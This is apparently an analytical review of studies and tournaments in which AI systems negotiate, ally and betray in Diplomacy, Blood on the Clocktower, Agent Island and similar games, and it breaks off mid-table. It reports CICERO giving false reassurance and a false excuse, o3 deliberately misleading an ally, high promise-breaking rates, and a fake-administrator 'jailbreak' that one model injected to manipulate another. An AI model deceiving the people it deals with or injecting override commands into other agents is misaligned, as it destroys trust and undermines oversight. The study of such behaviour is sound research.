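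In a further experiment, the researchers played 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent normal messages, only information about moves, or random messages from old human games. Sending information about moves worked best, but it added only 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as evidence that CICERO wins through tactics. It is good evidence about games among copies of CICERO, but Meta's simulations had already shown that CICERO reacts little to extra messages, whereas people might have noticed that the messages were random.

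Together, the two teams' results support the view that CICERO won most of its games because of its moves and that its messages helped a little. A more decisive test would be to restrict CICERO's messages in games against people and see whether it still won as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 such games, in which CICERO would send little beyond information about moves.

### Which kinds of talk go with success

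Talk might matter more for human players than it did for CICERO. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, looked for signs of this in about 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy. The researchers used a language model to label the messages for eight negotiation tactics, after comparing several models' labels with those of three experts on 128 messages. They then checked whether players who used a tactic gained more centres that year.

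| Tactic | What the player does | Correlation with centres gained (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust and understanding | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Speculates, or justifies a move | 0.18 |
| Apologies | Expresses regret about past moves | 0.18 |
| Compliments | Praises the recipient or their moves | 0.15 |
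| Reassurance | Offers support about the recipient's position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Shares opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive and, in a dataset this large, statistically significant, but they are small. The strongest accounts for less than 6% of the variation in yearly gains. Statistical models that used the tactics to predict players' success were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussion of moves, which CICERO's intents were built to produce, was the most useful predictor, followed by rapport.

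These correlations don't show that the talk caused the gains. Suppose France and Italy both want Munich to fall. They will exchange many messages to organise the attack, and France will gain a centre, but their shared interest in weakening Germany may explain both the messages and the gain. Skilled players may also write more and move better. Apologies may even result from the gains, since a player who has just betrayed a neighbour has something to apologise for and is also likely to be taking the neighbour's centres.

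Each tactic was also strongly correlated with the number of sentences a player wrote, so the researchers adjusted for length. They then compared eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres, and found that the winners used the tactics more throughout. These checks make it less likely that the amount of talk or a strong position explains the whole pattern, but they can't rule out skill, or an agreement that the players would have reached anyway. Ruling those out would require changing what a player writes while keeping the player and the position the same.

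The researchers also compared the tactics of people and language models. They had three models each write a reply to a player's last message in 1,000 negotiations from the human games. The models' mix of tactics differed from the human one, and all three used too little reassurance and shared too few personal thoughts. A model trained for step-by-step reasoning, mainly on mathematics and code, was furthest from the human mix. It differed most in how it discussed moves and shared information.

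Further training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining centres brought all the models closer to human style, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. But none of the models played a game in the study, so it doesn't show whether sounding more human would have won them allies. The models were also small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may negotiate differently.

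### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Meta presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths, and Meta's page about the league includes a video on how CICERO used honesty as a tactic. According to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, the three-time world champion Andrew Goff suggested that CICERO had become more honest as it developed, much as strong human players do.

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), a survey of deception by AI systems, drew the opposite conclusion from transcripts of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then told England it would help defend the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another, CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that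 it had expected Russia to attack first. On a third occasion, a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Members of Meta's team have explained CICERO's betrayals as changes of plan. They say that each message matches what CICERO intends when it sends it, but that the intention may change in response to the board or a conversation. This explanation fits the attack on Russia well, since CICERO's planner gave little weight to earlier promises.

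Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case is different because CICERO had already agreed on the attack with Germany when it reassured England. This objection is strong, but it doesn't quite prove that CICERO planned the lie. CICERO might have switched plans twice, or its language model might have generated a promise that the plan did not support. CICERO's intent for the current turn was a set of specific orders, and an offer to help if somebody attacked did not clearly contradict any of them. The language model was trained on human games, in which people do offer false reassurance before an attack, and the filter for contradictory messages missed some of them. A log of CICERO's intent at each message would help show which of these happened.

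The girlfriend remark was false, and no change of plan can explain it. CICERO was probably imitating the way people chat during online games, and its rules against remarks about life outside the game did not block it.

The two sides also mean different things by deception. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, which doesn't require an intention to lie. Meta's claim is about whether each message matched CICERO's plan when it was sent, so CICERO could meet Meta's standard and still fail Park and colleagues'. Wongkamjan and colleagues likewise count it as deception if a player changes plans without telling the other player, because the other player may act on the old promise.

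This broader standard matters more to someone deciding whether to ally with CICERO, because England loses the same centres whether CICERO lied or changed its mind. Meta's standard is more useful for finding out what the system was trying to do, but even by that standard CICERO was not fully honest, because the value filter could favour a message that left out something the recipient needed to know.

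The transcripts show that CICERO misled people, but not how often, because Park and colleagues chose which examples to present. Wongkamjan and colleagues' count of broken commitments suggests that CICERO kept its specific promises at least as well as people did. Both findings can be true, and in Diplomacy one false reassurance before an attack can hurt a partner more than dozens of small promises help.

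### What five-minute negotiations can test

The league shows that real people coordinated with an AI system, which a simulation could not have shown. They read CICERO's proposals, agreed to some of them and wrote matching orders, even though the agreements were not binding. CICERO gained this cooperation from strangers, using ordinary language, while other players competed for the same partners.

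But CICERO's relationships with other players were shallow. It sent about 130 messages per game, which over 16 turns is between one and two per turn to each of its six opponents, enough to propose a move and confirm it. All the negotiation in a full game took at most 80 minutes. Because players were anonymous, they could not carry a debt or a grudge into the next game, and CICERO never had to rebuild trust with somebody it had betrayed in an earlier one.

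CICERO also rarely had to persuade people to act against their own interests. It asked for moves that its planner predicted the other player might plausibly make, and these usually benefited that player. If Italy wants a weaker Germany, its support for the attack on Munich is weak evidence that CICERO could get Italy to make a real sacrifice. Wongkamjan and colleagues came closer to testing this by counting changed orders, but they did not measure whether the new orders were worse for the players who gave them.

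CICERO also never led a group. It negotiated with one player at a time, and a plan rarely needed more than one partner to work. Nobody had to accept its authority, take on a task for the benefit of the whole group or keep working after a setback. If a partner dropped out, CICERO could look for another among the players already in the game, who also needed allies.

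## Diplomacy tournaments among language models

Unlike CICERO, general-purpose language models play Diplomacy from a written description of the board and some instructions. Any such model can take part, so tournaments can compare many models under the same conditions. They also record each model's private notes and its messages to other players. Their weakness as evidence on coalition management is that the partners are also language models, and small ones in the most careful experiments.

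### Every's AI Diplomacy

Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and makes AI software, launched AI Diplomacy in June 2025 and streamed the games live. It entered 18 models, seven to a game, and limited each to five messages a turn. The company wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in a competition or lie to win.

The best-known episodes involve o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to Every, o3 played Italy in one game and assured Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, of its friendship for more than 40 game years while arranging Germany's downfall. Every also reports that when Gemini, as Germany, seemed about to win, o3 led a coalition to stop it, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then changed course and won. Firstpost, a news site that summarised the results, adds that o3 drew a Claude model, made by Anthropic,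 away from its alliance with Gemini by suggesting a four-way draw was possible, and later eliminated Claude. Every found that the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat.

The coalition against Germany required more coordination than anything in CICERO's league games, where a plan rarely needed more than one partner. If the account is right, o3 got several players to act together and judged how long their cooperation would be useful to it. But when one player approaches 18 centres, all the others are about to lose, so they have a strong reason to combine against the leader no matter who suggests it. Every's summary doesn't show how much o3's messages influenced them beyond that.

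The private diaries are more informative about motives. Firstpost reports that o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". An observer with only the messages and orders could have explained the same behaviour as a change of plan, as Meta's team did for CICERO.

None of this shows how often the models deceive, because Every picked the episodes for an audience, and one of its three stated reasons for the project was that the games are fun to watch. Firstpost counts 15 games, in which o3 was the clear winner and Gemini 2.5 Pro won once. With seven seats per game, 18 models sharing the seats equally would have played about six games each. That is too few to rank them or to treat Claude's peacefulness as a settled trait. In simulated nuclear crises at King's College London, a Claude model's actions nearly always matched its signals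 while the stakes were low, but it went further than it had said it would once the conflict grew.

### The harness

Alex Duffy, who built AI Diplomacy, then worked with other researchers on a controlled version. They released their paper in August 2025, and AAAI, a large AI research conference, published it in March 2026. The paper centres on a harness, the software that describes the game to a language model, passes on its messages and carries out its moves.

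The harness describes the map to the models in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the routes to them, and the nearest supply centres the player doesn't own. For example, a model playing Italy with an army in Venice reads that an Austrian fleet is in neighbouring Trieste and that Tyrolia, also adjacent, is empty.

Every player also has a private diary, a list of goals, and a label for each other power (ally, friendly, neutral, unfriendly or enemy). After negotiating, the model writes a summary of what the players agreed. It is told to state which moves it intends to make, including those it has agreed to, and whether it intends to keep those agreements. It is also told that it won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so the summary must include anything important. If the model submits an illegal order, the harness prompts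 it again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold.

In their main comparison, Duffy and colleagues always had the tested model play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and games stopped in the game year 1925 if nobody had won. Fixing the country and the opponents removes two large sources of luck that would otherwise take more games to average out, and 20 games with o3 already cost about $250.

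The score adds up three things:

score = last year alive + supply centres + years remaining after a win

The published scores make sense only if the years count from 1900, so that 1925 is worth 25 points. A France that survives to 1925 with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37. A France that wins in 1919 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 6 = 49, and one that loses its last centre in 1910 scores 10. A typical model gets most of its points from survival alone.

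| Model | Diplomacy score | Chat rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The table lists eight of the 12 models for which Duffy and colleagues report a score. The chat ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The table shows that the models at the top did better than those at the bottom. But the margins of the leading models overlap, so it doesn't establish that o3 was better than Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, or even than Llama 3.3.

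Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.65, so chat ratings account for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that their test ranks models sensibly. It also means that a good score may be due largely to general ability, such as following a long prompt and writing legal orders, and the score alone can't separate this from skill with allies. Llama 3.3 has the lowest chat rating of the 12 but did nearly as well as the leaders, which is a reason not to read too much into either column.

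### o3 and Kimi-K2 without messages

Of the two highest scorers, o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, whereas Kimi-K2 was on much worse terms with them. Duffy and colleagues compared how the other players rated each tested model when it had an army of a given size, because players usually think worse of a neighbour as it grows. The harness converts the relationship labels into numbers from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally.

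Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations, though potentially helpful, could also hold o3 back, because a player with many friends may be reluctant to take their territory. They tested this by having both models play again in no-press games.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. o3's lead without messages is therefore hard to explain by luck, but there is no good evidence that it leads when messages are allowed.

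o3's lead was about 2.5 points smaller with messages than without them, but chance could easily have produced that difference, so it doesn't establish that conversation reduced the lead. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points for the lead with messages and about 1.3 for the lead without them. The difference between the two leads then has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the difference.

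Even if the effect is real, it has at least two explanations. o3 may have held back from attacking its friends, as Duffy and colleagues propose, or Kimi-K2 may have gained more from talking, for instance by threatening weak opponents into giving way. Duffy and colleagues report the gap between the models but not each model's own score without messages, so it isn't clear which model's score changed. The evidence is firmer that o3 played better than Kimi-K2 without messages. Part of o3's success in full-press games therefore came from its moves, as with CICERO.

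As they gained centres, nearly all the models labelled more of the other powers as enemies, although those powers' own labels stayed closer to neutral. This could be sound judgement, because a player close to winning has to take its last centres from another power. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, and Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (August 2025) describes it as softening as it grew stronger.

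### Lies, apologies and reasons

Full games are an inefficient way to study persuasion because many other factors affect the result. Duffy and colleagues therefore saved a single position and replayed it many times, a method they call Critical State Analysis. This takes about one-eightieth as much text as playing whole games.

The researchers chose a position in spring 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one phase of negotiation to improve its standing, and the researchers told it which method to use: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak". For the jailbreak, Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey and answer "Yes, my liege." Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials of each method, while Mistral Small played the six other powers.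 An attempt succeeded if a power changed its label for Turkey from enemy to anything better.

Lies and apologies worked markedly better than reasoned argument or appeals to empathy or fairness. Duffy and colleagues put the success rate at 11% for lies and 31% for the jailbreak, which was a fake command. The confidence intervals for reasoned argument and the two appeals all included zero. The jailbreak also moved the labels more than twice as far as any honest or dishonest argument. Results depended heavily on which model was doing the persuading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, and GPT-4.1 mini had almost no effect unless it used the jailbreak.

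This is good evidence that one small model was easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show which methods work best on people. A fake administrator's command exploits the way language models follow instructions, and no human player would obey it. Reasons may likewise have had little effect on Mistral Small because of its limited ability to follow an argument.

The measure is also weak. Changing a label from enemy to unfriendly commits a player to nothing, and the experiment stopped before anybody wrote orders. If Turkey apologises and Austria upgrades it to neutral, Austria might then leave Turkey alone or might attack as planned. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a more demanding test for CICERO, in which they looked for changed orders.

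One of the paper's case studies does show a model giving up something valuable. o3, playing Russia, demanded Constantinople from Turkey in return for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, could have defended its position but agreed. Russia took the city, moved on to Ankara and had eliminated Turkey by the end of 1905. Kimi-K2 used its last message to give Russia information about Italy. If o3 did persuade Kimi-K2, this is more impressive than most of CICERO's persuasion, because CICERO mostly asked for moves that suited the other player. But this is a single case, and Kimi-K2 may simply have misjudged the position.

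### Counting broken promises

Duffy and colleagues tested how reliable the models were as partners by tracking the promises that four of them made while playing France, over eight games each. They used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges. One identified promises in France's messages and, if there were several, selected only the one it was most confident about. The other compared each promise with France's next orders and decided whether France had kept it.

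Average promise-breaking rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The rates for each kind of promise were as follows.

| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence, such as a non-aggression pact | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
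| To support another unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Three of the models broke promises of support more often than any other kind, while Mistral Small broke promises of a joint attack slightly more often than promises of support. A partner that fails to give promised support about 70% of the time is nearly useless for taking Munich, whatever its reasons.

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates. They suggest that the models understand how much each promise would restrict them, offering neutrality because it is easy to keep and breaking the promises that would restrict them most. That reading assumes that the models broke their promises on purpose, which the method can't establish.

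### Betrayal or error

Suppose France promises that its army in Burgundy will support an Italian attack on Munich, and the army then holds. France may have lied. It may also have meant to help but written an illegal order, or left the promise out of the summary it wrote before its orders. A judge who sees only the promise and the orders will mark the promise as broken in all three cases.

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and Duffy and colleagues note that the models seldom used support orders and often got them wrong. The standard prompt made promises to support another power particularly hard to keep. It listed each model's possible orders but left out support for other powers' units, which the models were instructed to work out for themselves. A model could copy its own moves from the list, but to support an Italian move into Munich, it had to write the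 order itself.

Invalid orders can't account for everything, since even 14% is far below 70%. Habit may explain some of the rest. Many of the models, especially the small ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Support made up 35% of Mistral Small's promises, the largest share of any of the four, yet 58.9% of its orders under the early prompts were holds. A player that often promises support but usually holds will break many promises without gaining anything.

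The judge's instructions probably raised the count further. They treat "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements, so a proposal that Italy turned down could still count as France's promise. Conditional offers also count, even though France has no duty to honour one if Italy doesn't do its part. And because the judge checks only the next set of orders, an offer to help in the autumn can look broken in the spring.

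Duffy and colleagues tested the judging on 50 messages by running GPT-4o at three randomness settings. The verdicts agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate, and it makes the method look better than it is, because a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. Experts had already found many false alarms in Wongkamjan and colleagues' automatic count for CICERO's games.

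The top two rows of the table are better evidence of intent. France keeps a promise to stay neutral by doing nothing, so a forgetful or confused model will tend to keep it by accident, especially since the harness turns failed orders into holds. Breaking it usually takes a deliberate order to attack. Kimi-K2 broke 29.9% of these promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 10.4%. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks more often than the others, but that explains only a few points of its higher overall rate of broken promises, which would still have been about 48% with Gemini's mix of promises. Kimi-K2 seems to have been the less trustworthy partner, although eight games per model is limited evidence of how much less.

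The count can also be wrong in the other direction, as a case from Kimi-K2's games shows. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, complained that Italian armies in Tyrolia and Venice were threatening Munich. It told Italy to withdraw them or face war, offering in return to send its own army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied fully. In spring 1908 Kimi-K2 deliberately invaded Italy with the army in Tuscany, writing in its diary that the move to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. But a judge who checked France's promise against its next orders would probably have found that the army went to Tuscany as agreed and marked the promise as kept.

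### Better ways to measure it

Newer studies of promise-breaking in simpler games try to record intentions separately from actions. *When Agents Lie* has each model write a private plan, then make a public announcement, then act. Models that departed from their announcements had usually written the departure into their private plans, which distinguishes these cases from errors in carrying out a plan. The plans included the departure in more than 90% of cases under the conditions that produced the most deception.

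This setup may cause some of the deception it measures, because asking a model for both a private plan and a public one might suggest that the two can differ. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, therefore ran a resource-gathering simulation with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 still produced deceptive messages, and more of them when the agents' goals were fully aligned (28.65%) than when they competed (21.65%). Self-interest is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

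The same doubt applies to the Diplomacy harness. Before every set of orders, its summary prompt asks models whether they intend to keep their agreements, which reminds them that they don't have to. The answers are still a useful record, because comparing them with the orders would distinguish a France that wrote "I will not support Italy" from one that wrote "I will support Italy" and then got the order wrong. The published promise-breaking rates don't make this distinction, but Duffy and colleagues have released their data, so someone else might be able to.

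Counting the opportunities to gain from betrayal would also help. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) works out in advance where a player could gain by breaking a promise, and sorts each broken promise by its effect on the player and on the group. In Diplomacy, this would distinguish a France that breaks a promise and gains a centre from one that breaks a promise and loses Munich. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception in professional tasks, compares neutral versions of a task with versions that add pressure or a reward for deceiving. Critical State Analysis could do the same with a saved position, replaying it once with an undefended Italian centre next to the French army and once without. Confusion should produce about as many broken promises in both versions, so any excess in the tempting one would be a fair estimate of betrayal.

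### How much depends on the prompt

Models played badly at first, mostly because they held their units still. Duffy and colleagues revised the instructions three times without retraining any model. They first told the models to support their own attacks before those of allies. In the second revision, they wrote that nearly every hold wastes a turn. In the third, they told the models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", made them list the centres they would capture, and added examples of support orders. Over the three revisions, Mistral Small's share of holds fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%.

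Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the last prompt. Ten games is a small sample, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

Most of that improvement had little to do with diplomacy. The new prompts told the model to attack and to put its own attacks ahead of its allies', and the model captured nearly twice as many centres. A model can therefore go from poor to dominant play, at least against weak opponents, without getting better at recruiting or keeping partners. A higher win rate is not enough by itself to show that a model manages coalitions better.

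Prompt wording affects larger models too. The publication Every reports that an aggressive prompt turned OpenAI's GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender", while Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic instructions. The models' ranking depends on the prompt, so a low score with one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't play well.

The prompts probably also affect honesty. Even the basic version, which Duffy and colleagues describe as minimal, tells each player to pursue world domination, expand aggressively and accept nothing short of 18 centres. A model that follows these instructions literally has no reason to stay loyal to an ally for a shared draw. Its promise-breaking rate describes its conduct under that prompt, and it might keep its promises more often if a draw had some value. Claude's preference for peace in Every's games might likewise give way to a stronger prompt,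 in which case its refusal to betray allies would not show that it was unable to betray them.

### Rankings in 2026

More recent evidence is limited. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a table that circulated in June 2026, lists 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58%, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. The lowest-ranked model, with 4.5 billion parameters, has 31%. CodeSOTA doesn't explain what the percentages measure, who the opponents were or how many games each model played, so a lead of two or three points can't be interpreted. If the table is roughly right, o3 was still close to the top a year after Every's tournament, and the newest models on the list, from late 2025, were not far ahead of it.

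An unreviewed chart posted online in September 2026 reportedly shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead in skill while lying little, and Claude models lying most. No source benchmark for the chart has been found.

Such a ranking would contradict the 2025 picture of Claude as an honest loser, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the models had changed, because how often a model lies seems to depend heavily on the setting and on how researchers count lies. In *PieArena* (2026), a test based on realistic negotiations, Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of 39.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.7%, compared with 11.3% for xAI's Grok 4. Yet a Gemini model had the best record of keeping promises among the four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked.

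## Alliances and secret teams in other games between models

Diplomacy mixes talk with tactics, and CICERO and o3 both succeeded partly because they made good moves. Some other games have no board, and players win or lose by vote, so talk should matter more. Language models have played several of these games against one another, as well as a bargaining game with chips. The results help show whether the scheming in Every's tournament came from the models or from the rules of Diplomacy.

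### A hidden team in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a party game similar to Werewolf and Mafia. Every player secretly belongs to a good or an evil team and has a role with a special power. The evil players know their teammates, and one of them is the Demon. The good players start out knowing only their own roles. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills somebody. The good team tries to execute the Demon before the evil team kills them all.

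Evil players don't have to recruit one another, and they have no reason to split up because they win or lose together. The game instead tests whether a coalition can agree on a plan in secret, keep its lies consistent for days and adapt when new information comes out. The coalition also needs votes from players outside it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, spent about $20,000 having models play the game and described the results in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (November 2026). His rankings come from 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. The two models then replayed the same deal with the sides swapped, so neither benefited from an easier hand.

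OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo is a rating system from chess that turns a difference in rating, D, into an expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With D = 430, the exponent is −1.075 and 10^(−1.075) is about 0.084, so the expected share is 1/1.084, or 92%. This is a prediction from the ratings, not a count of games between the two models. The ratings also depend on how both did against other models.

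If the prediction is right, Astra must do well on both sides. Even if it won every game as the good team, it would have to win 84% as the evil team to average 92%. But a high win rate for liars can also mean the other side is easy to fool. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from the good role and that the two companies' models are nearly level at lying. Patel's explanation, quoted in the weekly newsletter *AI #194*, is similar. He finds that OpenAI's models have become much more sceptical of any single piece of evidence, while Anthropic's tend to take reported information at face value.

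### The sacrificed teammate

In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good one. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil. Another evil player, Alex, had a power that would keep helping the team even if he died. Alex privately told Harper, "I'm expendable", and suggested that Harper accuse him.

Harper did, and the good players executed Alex. One of them was the Undertaker, whose power reveals an executed player's role, and he announced that Alex really had been evil. The good team concluded that Harper was an honest Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and survived to the end, when evil won.

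The good team mistakenly treated a true accusation as proof of loyalty. The Undertaker had shown that Alex was evil, but an evil player who knows its teammates can accurately accuse one of them whenever that is useful.

Patel describes an even more elaborate plan by Opus 5.5, playing evil against Opus 4.6. The good team had identified the Demon. One evil player had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died, so it joined the calls for an execution. It also proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the town should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. This was a trap, because the good team loses immediately if it executes the Saint. The Saint accepted the deal, expecting the Demon's death to end the game. The condemned Demon used its last words to hold the town to the deal.

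Both plans depend on predicting what the other players will conclude from an event that hasn't happened yet. That is more sophisticated than most of the deception in the Diplomacy tournaments, where a typical lie concealed the next move. But Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do, not how often they do it.

They also provide little evidence of whether a model could persuade a partner to accept a real loss. Alex gave up nothing that mattered, because a dead evil player still wins if the team wins. In Diplomacy, by contrast, Kimi-K2 gave up a territory it needed when it handed Constantinople to o3.

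Patel also says the games show limits in how well current models strategise and reason over long periods. The weakness he describes in Anthropic's models is partly a problem with long-term reasoning, because a player who accepts each report as it arrives will miss a contradiction with something said two days earlier. OpenAI's models did better by weighing new evidence against everything that had happened on previous days.

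Some of this weakness may be due to the harness. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, which describes a separate project based on the same game, reports that models at first treated the game as a story to tell rather than a puzzle to solve. The developers then made every model write out several possible explanations of the evidence before acting. Performance improved significantly across all models, even those already trained to reason step by step.

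Clocktower Radio's leaderboard also shows that models with similar overall ratings can have different win rates as good and evil. Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro are practically tied at the top, with 1747 and 1743 points and margins of error of about 100. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. They have played only 34 and 26 matches, so the difference in their evil win rates could be luck. Still, the evil win rate is more relevant to secret coordination than the combined rating, which doesn't show it separately.

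### Agent Island and the votes of former allies

Agent Island (Murphy, 2026) is modelled on the television show *Survivor* and covers more of coalition management than Clocktower does. Seven different models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every remaining player picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the group and votes in secret to eliminate someone. The last two players then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner.

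A player therefore has to choose partners, persuade them to vote a certain way and keep their support from round to round. Because only one player can win, it must also abandon them eventually, and a betrayed partner may decide the final, whereas an eliminated ally in Diplomacy has no further say.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill value, λ, using a method named Plackett–Luce. It assumes that a player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the total skill at the table:

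chance of winning = λ(player) / (sum of all seven players' λ)

GPT-5.5 has an estimated skill of 5.64. Against six players with a skill of 1, it would win 5.64/11.64 of its games, or 48%. It won 68 of 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% it would win if all seven players won equally often.

| Model | Skill (λ) | 95% interval | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73 to 7.97 | 152 | 68 |
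| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.57 | 249 | 77 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.86 | 1.84 to 4.21 | 249 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69 to 3.60 | 254 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38 to 3.05 | 268 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 | 1.25 to 2.78 | 270 | 56 |
| o3 | 1.50 | 0.71 to 2.69 | 46 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 16 | 0 |

The table gives the top six models and two from the Diplomacy tournaments. GPT-5.5's lead is very unlikely to be luck, but the order of the next five is uncertain.

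This is better evidence of social skill than a Diplomacy score, because a model can't win by moving its armies well. General ability still helps, since a player has to remember who promised what and write a convincing speech. A model might also survive by being too harmless to attract votes, but it would then need to win over the eliminated players.

Murphy also found that models favoured finalists from their own company. In finals between models from two companies, sharing a company with a finalist made a voter 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose it (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's models it was 3.7 points, which may be due to chance.

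The players didn't know one another's identities, so this isn't necessarily loyalty. Models from one company may recognise a familiar style, or may just find the same arguments convincing. Either way, it complicates the ranking, because the top four are all OpenAI models and sometimes had other OpenAI models voting on whether they won. Murphy accepts that the finding casts doubt on the scoring method, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing.

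### How models end alliances

The *Elimination Game Benchmark*, an older test with similar rules, has eight players and covers models released up to early 2025. Players rank one another as partners for private talks and can send their partner three short messages before each vote. GPT-4.5 and a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest scores, which were almost identical.

In its published excerpts, several models plan to drop an ally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had to break with its closest partner, who was too strong to face in the final. DeepSeek R1 proposed to keep another player, P6, "trusting until we pivot". Diplomacy players also have to decide when to drop an ally.

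The excerpts also show players losing track of the game. Some tried to target a player who was already out, and others introduced themselves by the wrong name. Other players who noticed these mistakes sometimes took them as deception or as a reason to look for a more reliable ally. So basic errors can end an alliance that nobody wants to end, just as CICERO's contradictions made it a difficult partner.

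The benchmark also reports how often each model betrays someone it has talked to in private. This is a looser measure than the promise-breaking rate in Diplomacy because the two players may never have agreed on anything. Late in the game, a player may have talked privately with everyone who is left, so any vote it casts would count as a betrayal.

### So Long Sucker and the "alliance bank"

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950 as a game that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. According to *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a player who runs out of chips must ask the others for more or drop out, and the last one left wins. The game tests whether a player can get help from others when it has little to offer in return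 and choose the right time to betray them.

The January 2026 LessWrong post *So Long Sucker* used the game of that name to compare four models over 162 matches. The ranking reversed when players started with more chips, which makes the game longer and more complicated.

| Model | Wins with three chips each | Wins with seven chips each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 90% |

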